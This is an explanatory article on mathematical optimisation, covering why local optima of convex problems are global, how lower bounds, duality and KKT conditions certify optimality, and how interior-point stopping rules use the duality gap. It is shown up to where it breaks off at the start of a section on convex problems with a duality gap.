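# Global and local optima: why the best solution can be certified in convex problems and usually not in non-convex ones

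## What do global optimum, local optimum and certificate mean?

Mathematical optimisation means finding the best choice among many allowed ones, where a single number measures how good each choice is. Investors use it to pick trades, and engineers use it to set the control surfaces of aircraft. In statistics and machine learning, the choice is a list of model parameters, and the number to minimise is the model's error on a set of data. An optimisation method returns one choice, but whether anyone can prove that no better one exists depends more on the problem's shape than on its size. Such proofs are usually available and easy to check for convex problems, but unavailable for most others, with some important exceptions.

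The diet problem is an old textbook example of an optimisation problem. A shopper wants to buy food as cheaply as possible while getting at least a minimum amount of each nutrient. The quantities of the various foods are the variables. The total cost is the *objective*, the function the shopper wants to minimise. The constraints are the nutrient minimums and the rule that no quantity can be negative. Any shopping list that satisfies every constraint is a *feasible point*, however expensive it is. In general, x stands for the list of variables, which may have one entry or a billion, and f(x) is the value of the objective at x. Maximising f is the same as minimising −f, so it is enough to discuss minimisation.

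The *optimal value*, written f*, is the lowest value that feasible points reach or come arbitrarily close to. A *global optimum* is a feasible point whose value equals f*. There may be several. For example, (x² − 1)² reaches its optimal value of 0 at both x = 1 and x = −1. There may also be none, as in two one-variable examples from Boyd and Vandenberghe's lecture slides for *Convex Optimization*. Over the positive numbers, 1/x has optimal value 0, but no x attains it, and −log x is unbounded below, so its optimal value is −∞.

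A feasible point x is a *local optimum* if, for some distance R > 0, no feasible point within R of x is better than x. R can be tiny. Every global optimum is also a local optimum, but a local optimum can be much worse than other feasible points. For example, the function x³ − 3x has a local minimum of −2 at x = 1, but it decreases without limit as x goes to −∞. A local optimum that is not global is called *spurious*.

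### A curve with two valleys

One small function is enough to show the difficulty:

f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x

There are no constraints, so every number x is feasible. Without the term 0.3x, the graph would be a symmetrical W. That term tilts it, so the left valley is lower than the right one. The slope of f is zero at three points, called the *stationary points*.

| x | f(x) | Slope | Curvature (second derivative) | What it is |
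|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.036 | −0.305 | 0 | 8.87 | global minimum |
| 0.075 | 1.011 | 0 | −3.93 | top of the hump |
| 0.960 | 0.294 | 0 | 7.06 | spurious local minimum |

Gradient descent is the simplest method for a problem like this, and variants of it train neural networks. The gradient is the list of the objective's slopes, one for each variable, and this problem has only one variable. From a starting point, the method repeatedly takes a step downhill in proportion to the gradient until the steps become negligible. With a step of 0.1 times the slope, a run that starts at x = 1 goes to 0.970, then 0.963, then 0.961, and settles at 0.960. A run that starts at x = −1 goes to −1.030, then −1.035, and settles at −1.036. The slope is 0.3 at both starting points, and only the choice of starting point determined which run reached the better valley.

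Someone who had only the run from x = 1 could not find out that it had gone wrong. At the end of the run the slope is zero and the curvature is positive, as they should be at the bottom of a valley. The value, 0.294, means little unless we know what other values are possible. Suppose we keep the function as it is to the right of the hump and replace everything to the left with a level line at height 1.011. Now x = 0.960 is the global minimum, yet gradient descent from x = 1 takes exactly the same steps as before, with the same values, slopes and curvatures. No calculation based on those numbers can tell the two problems apart, so none can settle whether 0.960 is the best point.

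You can find the best point of a one-variable function by plotting it, but you can't plot a function of a thousand variables. El Ghaoui, in *Hyper-Textbook*, calls local optima "the curse of general optimization", because most algorithms tend to get trapped in them where they exist. Boyd and Vandenberghe write that local methods also "provide no information about how suboptimal the point found is".

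### Convex sets, convex functions, convex problems

A set is *convex* if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. A filled disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment joining its tips passes outside it. The set of whole numbers is not convex either, because it contains 0 and 1 but not the numbers between them. A problem in which some variable must be a whole number, such as the number of lorries to buy, is therefore not convex, even when everything else about it is simple.

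A function is convex if its domain is a convex set and its graph never rises above the straight chord between any two points on it. In symbols, for any two points x and y and any θ between 0 and 1,

f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y).

The left side is the height of the graph at a point between x and y, and the right side is the height of the chord there. The graph of a convex function can be a bowl or a straight line, since a straight line lies exactly on its own chords. The two-valley function fails the test because halfway between its two minima, at x = −0.038, the graph has height 0.99 and the chord has height −0.006. A function is convex exactly when the region on and above its graph is a convex set.

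A *convex problem* is the minimisation of a convex function over a convex set. Boyd and Vandenberghe use a slightly stricter definition, in which each inequality constraint must be written as "convex function ≤ 0" and each equality constraint must be linear. In their example, the constraints are x₁/(1 + x₂²) ≤ 0 and (x₁ + x₂)² = 0. The points that satisfy both form a half-line, which is a convex set, but neither constraint has the required form. Rewriting them as x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0 gives the same half-line and meets the stricter definition. The difference matters mostly for software, which has to detect convexity from the formulas.

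A curved problem need not be hard if all the curvature is upward. According to the slides, the classical view that linear problems are easy and curved ones are hard is wrong.

### The two halves of "this is the best"

A feasible point x̂ is a global optimum if f(x̂) equals the optimal value f*, which means that both f* ≤ f(x̂) and f* ≥ f(x̂) hold.

One of them is f* ≤ f(x̂). Because x̂ is feasible, the lowest possible value cannot be higher than f(x̂). Anyone can check this bound by verifying that x̂ satisfies the constraints and evaluating the objective once. In the example, the point 0.960 shows that f* is at most 0.294.

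The other claim, f* ≥ f(x̂), means that every feasible point has a value of at least f(x̂). A single feasible point with a lower value disproves it, as the point with value −1.036 does for the one with value 0.960. But failing to find such a point, even in a long search, doesn't prove the claim, because there are infinitely many feasible points, or in whole-number problems far too many to check. Proving it requires an argument that covers all of them together.

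A *lower bound* is a number L that someone has proved to be no larger than f*. A *certificate* is data that lets anyone check cheaply that a lower bound, and so a claim of optimality, is true. The two-valley function has a certificate that fits on one line:

(x² − 1)² + 0.3x = (x² − 1.1)² + 0.2(x + 0.75)² − 0.3225

Multiplying out both sides gives x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x + 1, so the two expressions are the same function. The right-hand side is two squared terms, which cannot be negative, minus 0.3225. So f(x) ≥ −0.3225 for every number x, tested or not. Finding the numbers 1.1, 0.2 and 0.75 takes some ingenuity, but checking them takes a minute of school algebra and doesn't require knowing where they came from.

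The *optimality gap* of a point is its value minus the best known lower bound. At x = −1.036 the gap is −0.305 + 0.3225, or about 0.017, so no other point can beat this one by more than about 0.017. For many purposes that is as good as a proof of optimality, which would require a gap of zero. At x = 0.960 the gap is about 0.617. A large gap can mean that the point is poor or that the bound is weak. For example, −100 is also a valid lower bound for this function, and using it would make the gap large at every point. Here the point is 0.600 above the global minimum, which accounts for nearly all of the gap.

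Certificates are useful well beyond optimisation. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that a program for any complicated task should return an easily checked proof with its answer, because otherwise the user cannot tell whether a bug has made the answer wrong. Their introductory example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. If they can, the colouring itself is the proof. If they cannot, the program can return a closed loop with an odd number of links. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when the number of links is odd. A network of n points has 2ⁿ possible colourings, and one odd loop rules out all of them, much as the line of algebra above rules out every value below −0.3225. The user has to understand why an odd loop proves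 that no two-colouring exists, but not why every network that cannot be two-coloured contains one, or how the program found it. The certificate therefore protects her even if the algorithm is wrong in principle.

### Polynomial time, NP and "unless P = NP"

Computer scientists have standard terms for how hard it is to find such things. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists call such methods "efficient", although one that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that polynomial-time methods can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time method can check. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives the subset-sum question as one of many examples: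 given some positive whole numbers and a target, do some of the numbers add up to exactly the target? For 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 with target 101, the answer is yes, and 23 + 31 + 47 proves it. Finding the right subset can be much harder than checking it, since a list of 100 numbers has about 10³⁰ subsets and no known method is fast on every list. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP, usually because any of those problems can be quickly translated into it. Subset sum is NP-hard, and so are many practical scheduling and routing problems. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method. Saying that no polynomial-time method solves a problem "unless P = NP" therefore means that such a method would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

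Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the question was still open on 3 December 2026, even after the November proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he is sure P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof. He also points out that even if P ≠ NP, software can work well on the problems people care about. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient method for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, which may or may not come up in practice.

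The definition of NP requires short certificates for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. Suppose the question is whether an optimisation problem has a feasible point with value below t. Any such point certifies a "yes". A "no" means that t is a lower bound, and the definition does not guarantee a short proof of that. Cook notes that theorists do not expect such proofs always to exist for the hardest problems in NP. If they are right, some true lower bounds have no short certificate.

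## Why is every local optimum of a convex problem also global?

A convex problem has no spurious local optima, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take a feasible point x, and suppose that somewhere in the feasible set, perhaps very far away, there is a better point y, so that f(y) < f(x). Move from x a fraction θ of the way towards y and call the point there z. The feasible set is convex, so it contains the whole segment from x to y, and z is feasible. The objective is convex too, so its graph at z is no higher than the chord:

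f(z) ≤ (1 − θ)f(x) + θf(y) < f(x).

So z is also better than x. This holds for every θ above 0, and a small enough θ puts z as close to x as we like. If there is a better point anywhere, there are therefore better points right next to x, and x is not a local optimum. Hence every local optimum is also global.

The proof needs both the objective and the feasible set to be convex. Suppose we minimise f(x) = x over the numbers that lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The objective is convex, but the feasible set has a gap between 1 and 2. The point x = 2 is a local optimum but not a global one, because the segment from it to any better point crosses the gap. If the variables must be whole numbers, every feasible point is a local optimum, because no other feasible point lies within a distance of ½. The two-valley function of the last section has no constraints, so its non-global local optimum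 comes from the non-convex objective. From x = 0.960 to x = −1.036, the chord falls steadily from 0.294 to −0.305, while the graph first climbs to 1.011, above the chord.

### The tangent stays below the whole graph

A method that has stopped at x can't inspect every nearby point, but it usually has the gradient there. To use it, write the chord inequality as f(x + θ(y − x)) − f(x) ≤ θ(f(y) − f(x)) and divide both sides by θ. The left side is now the average slope over the first part of the trip from x to y. As θ shrinks to 0, it becomes the slope at x itself in the direction of y. That slope is ∇f(x)·(y − x): multiply each entry of the gradient by the change in that variable and add up the results. This gives the first-order inequality,

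f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y.

The right side is the height at y of the tangent line (with more variables, the tangent plane) that touches the graph at x. For f(x) = x² and x = 3, that height is 6y − 9, and y² − (6y − 9) = (y − 3)², which is never negative.

The values of f(x) and ∇f(x) at a single point determine the whole tangent, and the inequality makes that tangent a lower bound on f everywhere. If the gradient is zero, the tangent is level, so f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y, which makes x a global optimum. If the gradient is not zero, any better point y must satisfy ∇f(x)·(y − x) < 0, which rules out half of the space. *Optimality conditions and convexity* (Udell, 2025) also proves the converse, that a differentiable function is convex if it satisfies the inequality everywhere.

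Convex functions can agree near one point and differ elsewhere, just like the two functions in the last section that agree near 0.960. But they all lie on or above the tangent they share at that point, so if the tangent is level, the point is a global minimum of all of them.

The two-valley function violates the inequality at its spurious minimum, 0.960. The slope there is zero, so the inequality would require f(y) ≥ 0.294 for all y, but f(−1.036) = −0.305. The curvature at 0.960 is positive, but a convex function has non-negative curvature at every point, and the curvature at the top of the hump is −3.93. At the global minimum, −1.036, the level tangent does lie below the whole graph, as it does at the global minimum of any smooth function without constraints, but the value and slope there are not enough to establish this.

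### Constraints and kinks

With constraints, the best point is often on the edge of the feasible set, where the gradient need not be zero. Over the numbers x ≥ 1, the function x² is lowest at x = 1, where its slope is 2. Every feasible y satisfies 2(y − 1) ≥ 0, so by the first-order inequality no feasible y has a value below 1. In general, a feasible point x of a convex problem is optimal exactly when

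∇f(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible y.

If the condition holds, the first-order inequality gives f(y) ≥ f(x) for every feasible y. If it fails for some feasible y, a short step from x towards y stays in the feasible set and lowers the objective. As Ahmadi points out in lecture notes from Princeton, this second argument does not need a convex objective. The condition is therefore necessary whether or not the objective is convex, and convexity makes it sufficient.

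Sometimes the condition is easy to check. If the only constraints are that no variable is negative, Boyd and Vandenberghe reduce it to one test per variable. The slope must be zero if the variable is positive, and zero or more if the variable is zero. For more complicated constraints, the check uses the weights of the dual problem, which the next section explains.

Many useful convex functions have kinks, where no gradient exists. The simplest is |x| at x = 0. The replacement is a *subgradient*, any g for which the first-order inequality holds:

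f(y) ≥ f(x) + g·(y − x) for all y.

At 0, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |x|, because every line through the origin with such a slope never rises above the V. Elsewhere the only subgradient is the ordinary slope, −1 or 1. A point is a global minimum exactly when 0 is one of its subgradients. This follows from putting g = 0 in the definition, though Boyd writes in *Subgradients* that it "seems trivial but isn't". The condition is useful because there are rules for calculating subgradients, such as the rule that the subgradients of a sum of convex functions are the sums of their subgradients. In |x| + (x − 0.3)², for example, the squared term has slope −0.6 at x = 0, so the subgradients of the whole function there run from −1.6 to 0.4. These include 0, so x = 0 is the global minimum. Statisticians add absolute-value penalties to their objectives because this effect sets many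 parameters to exactly zero.

The common rule of stopping when the gradient is small can fail for functions with kinks. For example, |x| has its minimum at 0, but its slope is 1 at x = 0.000001, just as it is at x = 1,000.

### Bounding the distance to the best value

Methods usually stop near an optimum, not exactly at one, so the user needs a bound on f(x) − f*. If x* is an optimum, putting y = x* in the first-order inequality gives

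f(x) − f* ≤ ∇f(x)·(x − x*).

The right side contains x*, which is unknown, so a small gradient alone does not guarantee a value close to the minimum. For example, the function x²/20,000,000 has a slope of only 0.001 at x = 10,000, yet its value there is 5 above the minimum. Computing a bound requires some other fact about the problem in place of x*, and there are three common choices.

If the user knows that some optimum lies within distance R of x, the gap is at most ‖∇f(x)‖·R. Here ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

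Or the user may know that the function is *strongly convex*, which means that for some μ > 0 it satisfies a stronger form of the first-order inequality:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖².

For a smooth function, this means that the curvature is at least μ at every point and in every direction. The right side is now a bowl with its lowest point at y = x − ∇f(x)/μ, where its height is f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ). No value of f can be lower than that, so the gap is at most ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ).

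The third choice needs a bounded feasible set but no constants. Since x* is somewhere in the set, the user can replace it with the worst case, the feasible point v that maximises ∇f(x)·(x − v). This maximum is the *Frank-Wolfe gap*, named after an algorithm that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Pokutta (2023), in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, explains that each step of that algorithm produces the gap as a by-product. The step finds v by minimising a linear function over the feasible set, then moves part of the way from x towards v. For a convex objective, the gap is zero exactly when x is optimal.

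The function f = x₁² + 2x₂² has optimal value 0. At the point (0.1, 0.1), its value is 0.03 and its gradient is (0.2, 0.4), so ‖∇f‖² = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The curvature is 2 in the first variable and 4 in the second, so μ = 2. For the Frank-Wolfe gap, suppose both variables must lie between −1 and 1. The maximizing v is then the corner (−1, −1), and the gap is 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.66. The table repeats the calculation at a point ten times closer to the optimum.

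| Bound on f(x) − f* | What the user must know | At (0.1, 0.1) | At (0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity, ‖∇f‖²/(2μ) | μ = 2 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Gradient times radius, ‖∇f‖·R | An optimum lies within R = 1 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Frank-Wolfe gap | The feasible set | 0.66 | 0.061 |
| True gap | f* | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

All three bounds are valid, but the one from strong convexity is much the tightest. It shrinks a hundredfold between the two points, as the true gap does, while the others shrink only about tenfold. However, it is guaranteed to hold only if the value used for μ is not too large. If the user believed that μ was 20, the formula would give 0.005 at (0.1, 0.1), which is less than the true gap. A value that is too small is safe but makes the bound loose. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that constants like μ are usually unknown in practice. A common exception is when the user adds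 the penalty (μ/2)‖x‖² to a convex function, because the sum is strongly convex with at least the μ the user chose.

Averaging several tangents can give a tighter bound than the Frank-Wolfe gap, which uses only one. For x² between −1 and 1, the tangent at 0.5 is x − 0.25, which falls to −1.25 at the left end. The tangent at −0.5 falls to −1.25 at the right end. Their average is the level line −0.25, a much better lower bound on the true minimum of 0. It is valid because an average of lower bounds is also a lower bound. *Accuracy Certificates for Convex Optimization at Accelerated Rates via Primal-Dual Averaging* (Burns and Liang, 2026) builds certificates this way from the gradients that a method has already computed. It also adds a strongly convex term to the objective, small enough to have little effect on accuracy. With the paper's simpler methods, certifying that the gap is at most ε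 takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε. The accelerated method needs roughly 1/√ε, so a guarantee a hundred times tighter takes about ten times as many steps instead of a hundred.

*Recall What Is Missing* (2026) applies the Frank-Wolfe gap to the long-term memory of AI agents. The method chooses a few stored items and approximates the query by a weighted mixture of them. The gap is an upper bound on how much further the objective, a penalised approximation error, could fall if the mixture could use every candidate item. It is zero only if the current weights are already optimal. The guarantee applies only to that objective and pool of candidates, so it does not show that the chosen items are the ones the agent needs.

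All of these bounds also depend on convexity, so the user must first know that the objective is convex. For a non-convex objective, a Frank-Wolfe gap of zero shows only that the point is stationary (*Frank-Wolfe and friends*, 2021). For example, if we restrict the two-valley function to the numbers between −2 and 2, the Frank-Wolfe gap at 0.960 is zero, but the true gap is 0.600. Testing an arbitrary formula for convexity can be very hard, according to Ahmadi. Modellers usually avoid the test by building the objective from pieces they know to be convex, since sums and maximums of convex functions are convex, and so is a convex function of a linear expression.

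### A convex problem may have many minima, or none

A convex problem can have more than one optimum. For example, every x from −1 to 1 minimises the convex function max(0, |x| − 1). The optima always form a convex set, because the chord between any two of them is level and the graph can't rise above it. A *strictly convex* function, whose graph lies strictly below its chords, has at most one minimiser, because the midpoint between two would have a lower value than either.

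Convexity also does not guarantee that a minimum exists. The function eˣ is strictly convex and its optimal value is 0, but no x attains it. Gradient descent moves left forever, with smaller and smaller steps. There is no radius R because there is no optimum to be near. There is also no positive μ, because the curvature, also eˣ, falls towards zero as x decreases. Adding 0.05x² makes the function strongly convex, with exactly one minimum, at about x = −1.75.

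### Functions with the same guarantee but without convexity

Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, and some non-convex functions have this property too. For example, x²/(x² + 1) is a valley whose sides flatten out towards height 1. It is not convex, yet its only stationary point is the global minimum at 0. Mathematicians call functions with this property *invex*, B. D. Craven's shortening of "invariant convex".

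The formal definition, which goes back to a 1981 paper by M. A. Hanson, loosens the first-order inequality. A differentiable function is invex if there is some rule η(x, y), called a kernel, such that

f(y) − f(x) ≥ ∇f(x)·η(x, y) for all x and y.

A convex function satisfies this with η(x, y) = y − x. Ben-Israel and Mond (1986), in *What Is Invexity?*, give a short proof that a function is invex exactly when all its stationary points are global minima. If the gradient at x is zero, the right side is zero, so f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y. For the other direction, suppose every stationary point is a global minimum. Let η be 0 where the gradient is zero and (f(y) − f(x))∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖² elsewhere, which makes the two sides equal.

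This kernel can't be used in practice to bound f(y), because calculating it requires f(y) itself. The tangent doesn't give a valid lower bound either. At x = 2 the function x²/(x² + 1) has value 0.8 and slope 0.16, so its tangent has height 0.48 at the minimum, x = 0, where the true value is 0. Invexity guarantees that an exact stationary point is a global minimum, but it gives no bound at a point that is merely close to stationary. At x = 10, for example, the slope is only 0.002, but the value is 0.99 above the minimum.

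Invexity is also fragile, because the sum of two invex functions may not be invex. *Revisiting Invex Functions* (Nishioka, 2025) gives the example of x₁ − x₂² and −x₁. Neither has a stationary point, so both are invex, but their sum is −x₂², whose stationary points are maxima. Constraints can create local minima that are not global. If x₁ must lie between −1 and 0 and x₂ between −2 and 1, then x₁ − x₂² has a local minimum of −2 at (−1, 1), while its global minimum is −5 at (−1, −2). Neither problem arises if all the functions share one kernel, as convex functions do. The paper therefore derives explicit kernels for several families, including ratios of a non-negative convex function to a positive concave one (a function is concave if its negative is convex).

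Ratios of this kind occur in engineering. In *A class of nonconvex semidefinite programming*, Nishioka and Kanno (2025) study problems such as finding the lowest friction coefficient at which a robot hand can still hold an object. This problem is not convex because its constraints multiply the coefficient by the finger forces. But for any fixed coefficient, the permitted forces form a convex set, and raising the coefficient only loosens the constraints. Nishioka and Kanno prove that in problems with this structure, every point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard stationarity test for constrained problems, is globally optimal.

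A weaker condition called *quasiconvexity* does not guarantee that local minima are global. A function is quasiconvex if, for every level t, the points with value at most t form a convex set. Udell's notes state that local minima of such functions are global, but one of their own examples, the smaller of x and 0, is a counterexample. The function is flat around x = 5, with value 0, so 5 is a local minimum, but the value at x = −1 is −1.

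The computable bounds also hold for some non-convex functions. A *star-convex* function must satisfy the chord inequality only on segments that end at a global minimum. Dividing by θ as before gives f(x) − f* ≤ ∇f(x)·(x − x*), as *Frank-Wolfe algorithm for star-convex functions* (2025) shows, so the Frank-Wolfe gap is still an upper bound on the true gap. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which matters for neural networks, assumes the bound f(x) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ) directly and does not require convexity.

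## How does a convex problem supply a proof that its solution is the best?

The last section derived lower bounds from a gradient, and constraints can also give lower bounds. In a *linear program*, where the objective and every constraint are linear, the constraints supply a complete proof of optimality.

Take a diet problem with two foods and two nutrients. A unit of bread costs 2 and contains one unit of iron and one of protein. A unit of beans costs 3 and contains one unit of iron and three of protein. The shopper needs at least 4 units of iron and 6 of protein. With x units of bread and y units of beans, the problem is

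minimise 2x + 3y subject to x + y ≥ 4, x + 3y ≥ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Three units of bread and one of beans meet both requirements exactly and cost 9. To see whether a cheaper list exists, multiply the iron constraint by 1.5 and the protein constraint by 0.5, then add the two:

1.5(x + y) + 0.5(x + 3y) ≥ 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6, which simplifies to 2x + 3y ≥ 9.

The left side equals the cost, so every feasible list costs at least 9, and (3, 1) is a global optimum. The weights 1.5 and 0.5 are the certificate.

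Weights of 1 and 0.5 instead give 1.5x + 2.5y ≥ 7. The left side is less than the cost because x and y cannot be negative, so 7 is a valid but weaker lower bound. Weights of 2 and 0.5 give 2.5x + 3.5y ≥ 11, which is also true but does not bound the cost, because the left side exceeds 2x + 3y.

A good bound is also useful to someone who hasn't found the best list. The point (4, 1) is feasible and costs 11. With the weights 1.5 and 0.5, the shopper can prove that its cost is within 2 of the best possible, but with the weaker bound of 7 she can prove only that it is within 4.

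The search for the best weights is itself a linear program, the *dual problem*. Call the weights p and q. The bound is 4p + 6q, and it is valid as long as the weighted sum never charges more for a food than the shop does:

maximise 4p + 6q subject to p + q ≤ 2, p + 3q ≤ 3, p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0.

Economists read p and q as prices. Suppose a merchant sells pure iron and pure protein and wants to earn as much as possible by supplying the shopper's requirements, but cannot charge more for the nutrients in either food than the food itself costs. The best prices are 1.5 for iron and 0.5 for protein, and they bring in 9. For small changes, each price is also the rate at which the shopper's minimum cost rises with that requirement. If she needs 4.1 units of iron instead of 4, the cheapest list becomes (3.15, 0.95) and costs 9.15, a rise of 1.5 × 0.1. For a large change, the old prices still give a valid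 lower bound, though perhaps not a tight one. If she needs 8 units of iron, the bound is 15, while the cheapest list, 8 units of bread, costs 16.

Weights can also prove that a problem has no feasible point. Suppose the shopper's cupboard adds the constraint x + 2y ≤ 4. Adding half the iron constraint to half the protein constraint gives x + 2y ≥ 5, so no shopping list satisfies all the constraints. For a linear program, the question "is there a feasible point with cost below t?" therefore has a short certificate for either answer, a point for "yes" and a set of weights for "no". The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate only for "yes".

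### Putting a price on breaking the rules

The same idea works for curved problems. Write each constraint as gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, so that the iron constraint becomes 4 − x − y ≤ 0, and give each one a weight λᵢ ≥ 0. The *Lagrangian* adds the weighted constraints to the objective:

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ₁g₁(x) + … + λₘgₘ(x).

The Lagrangian L replaces each constraint with a weighted penalty. It adds λᵢ to the objective for each unit by which a point violates constraint i, and subtracts λᵢ for each unit by which the point is inside the limit. The weight on an equality constraint can have either sign, because an equality amounts to two opposite inequalities. The *dual function* d(λ) is the lowest value of L over all x, whether or not x satisfies the constraints.

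For any weights λ ≥ 0 and any feasible point x,

d(λ) ≤ L(x, λ) ≤ f(x).

The left inequality holds because d(λ) is the lowest value of L. The right one holds because gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 at a feasible point, so every term the Lagrangian adds to f(x) is zero or negative. So d(λ) is no larger than the value of f at any feasible point, and therefore no larger than f*, a result called *weak duality*.

The proof does not use convexity, so its lower bounds also hold for non-convex problems. An example is minimizing the two-valley function (x² − 1)² + 0.3x from the first section subject to x ≥ 0. The global optimum is now at x = 0.960, with value 0.294, because the constraint excludes the deeper valley. The Lagrangian is (x² − 1)² + (0.3 − λ)x. With λ = 0.3 it reduces to (x² − 1)², whose lowest value is 0, so 0 is a lower bound. For any other λ, the bound is below 0, because the squared term vanishes at x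 = 1 and x = −1 and the remaining term is negative at one of them. The best bound is therefore 0, which leaves a *duality gap* of 0.294 that no choice of weight can close.

For a non-convex problem, d(λ) can also be hard to evaluate, because this means finding the global minimum of L over x. If L is not convex in x, that can be as hard as solving the original problem. The dual problem is convex even when the original isn't. For each fixed x, L is a linear function of λ, so d is the minimum of a collection of linear functions and is therefore concave. Maximising a concave function is the same as minimising a convex one.

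### When the best bound equals the optimal value

*Strong duality* means that the best lower bound equals f*. To see why convex problems normally have this property, consider a problem with one constraint, g(x) ≤ 0, and loosen it to g(x) ≤ s. Let V(s) be the optimal value of the loosened problem, so that V(0) = f*. The bound d(λ) from a weight λ is the height at s = 0 of the highest line of slope −λ that stays on or below the graph of V. This bound equals f* only if the line touches the graph at s = 0.

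If the problem is convex, V is convex too. If one point is feasible for the limit s₁ and another for s₂, the point halfway between them satisfies the limit halfway between s₁ and s₂, and its objective value is at most the average of theirs. A convex graph has a supporting line at every boundary point, which Boyd and Vandenberghe state for convex sets in any dimension as the supporting hyperplane theorem. So some line touches the graph of V at s = 0 without rising above it, and its slope gives the weight. In the two-valley problem, V is level at 0.294 around s = 0 and drops to −0.305 once s reaches 1.036, where the constraint allows points in the deeper valley. Every line through the point at s = 0 therefore rises above that graph somewhere.

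The argument can still fail if the supporting line is vertical, because no finite weight corresponds to a vertical line. *Slater's condition* excludes this by requiring a feasible point where g(x) < 0. The problem is then still feasible for slightly negative s, so the graph of V continues to the left of s = 0 and a vertical line there would cut through it. With several constraints, only the curved ones need to hold strictly at that point. Under Slater's condition, a convex problem with a finite optimal value has no duality gap, and some set of weights attains the best bound. A linear program doesn't need the condition. If it has a feasible point and a finite optimal value, some set of weights proves that value optimal.

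### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

Suppose that a feasible point x and weights λ have f(x) = d(λ), so that each proves the other optimal. Then both inequalities in the proof of weak duality are equalities. Since d(λ) = L(x, λ), the point x minimises the Lagrangian, whose gradient there must be zero. Since L(x, λ) = f(x), every term λᵢgᵢ(x) is zero, so a constraint with room to spare must have weight zero. Together with feasibility, these facts make up the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

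- x satisfies every constraint.
- No weight on an inequality is negative.
- λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every constraint.
- ∇f(x) + λ₁∇g₁(x) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(x) = 0.

In a convex problem the converse also holds, so any x and λ that pass all four tests are optimal. The Lagrangian is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, so it is convex in x. A point where its gradient is zero is therefore its global minimum, which gives d(λ) = L(x, λ). The third condition gives L(x, λ) = f(x), so d(λ) = f(x), which proves that both are optimal. A user can run the tests without knowing how x and λ were found. In a non-convex problem, the gradient condition shows only that x is a stationary point of L, so d(λ) may be lower than L(x, λ) and the proof fails.

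One example is minimising x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 5, which means finding the point nearest the origin on or beyond a line. The constraint function is 5 − x₁ − 2x₂, with gradient (−1, −2), so the gradient condition gives 2x₁ = λ and 2x₂ = 2λ. If the constraint is tight, x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, so λ = 2 and the point is (1, 2), with value 5. The dual function is 5λ − 1.25λ², which gives a lower bound of 5 at λ = 2, matching the value at (1, 2). At λ = 1 the bound is 3.75, which is correct but weaker.

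### A stopping rule

Interior-point methods, which many solvers use for convex problems, produce weights as they run. For each constraint, they add a penalty of −(1/t) × log(slack) to the objective, where the slack is the amount by which the current point satisfies the constraint. The penalty grows without limit as the slack shrinks to zero, which keeps the point strictly inside the feasible set. A larger t weakens the penalty and lets the minimiser of the penalised objective move closer to the true optimum. The method finds this minimiser for one value of t, increases t, and starts again from there.

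At each of these minimisers, giving every constraint the weight 1/(t × slack) satisfies all the conditions of the dual problem. Weight × slack is then 1/t for every constraint, and the sum of these products equals the gap between the cost and the bound. The diet problem has four constraints, counting x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, so the gap is 4/t.

| t | Point (x, y) | Cost | Weights on iron and protein | Lower bound | Gap |
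|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.94, 1.85) | 11.440 | 1.260, 0.400 | 7.440 | 4 |
| 10 | (2.99, 1.07) | 9.207 | 1.496, 0.470 | 8.807 | 0.4 |
| 100 | (3.00, 1.01) | 9.020 | 1.500, 0.497 | 8.980 | 0.04 |

The user chooses a tolerance, and the method stops when the gap falls below it. Starting at t = 1, nine tenfold increases bring the gap below 10⁻⁸. This rule guarantees that the answer's objective value is within the tolerance of the optimum, which stopping when the steps become small does not. The user doesn't have to supply a curvature or a radius.

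The guarantee holds only if the weights are feasible for the dual problem, and rounding can make them infeasible. If a solver prints 1.4999 and 0.5001, the bound seems to be 4 × 1.4999 + 6 × 0.5001 = 9.0002, which is higher than the true optimum, so it cannot be right. These weights violate the constraint for beans, because 1.4999 + 3 × 0.5001 = 3.0002, slightly more than the beans' price of 3. Multiplying both weights by 3/3.0002 makes them feasible and lowers the bound to 8.9996. A careful checker redoes this arithmetic exactly and doesn't rely on the solver's reported gap.

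### A convex problem with a duality gap

If Slater's condition fails, a convex problem can have a gap that no weights close. The standard example has two variables:

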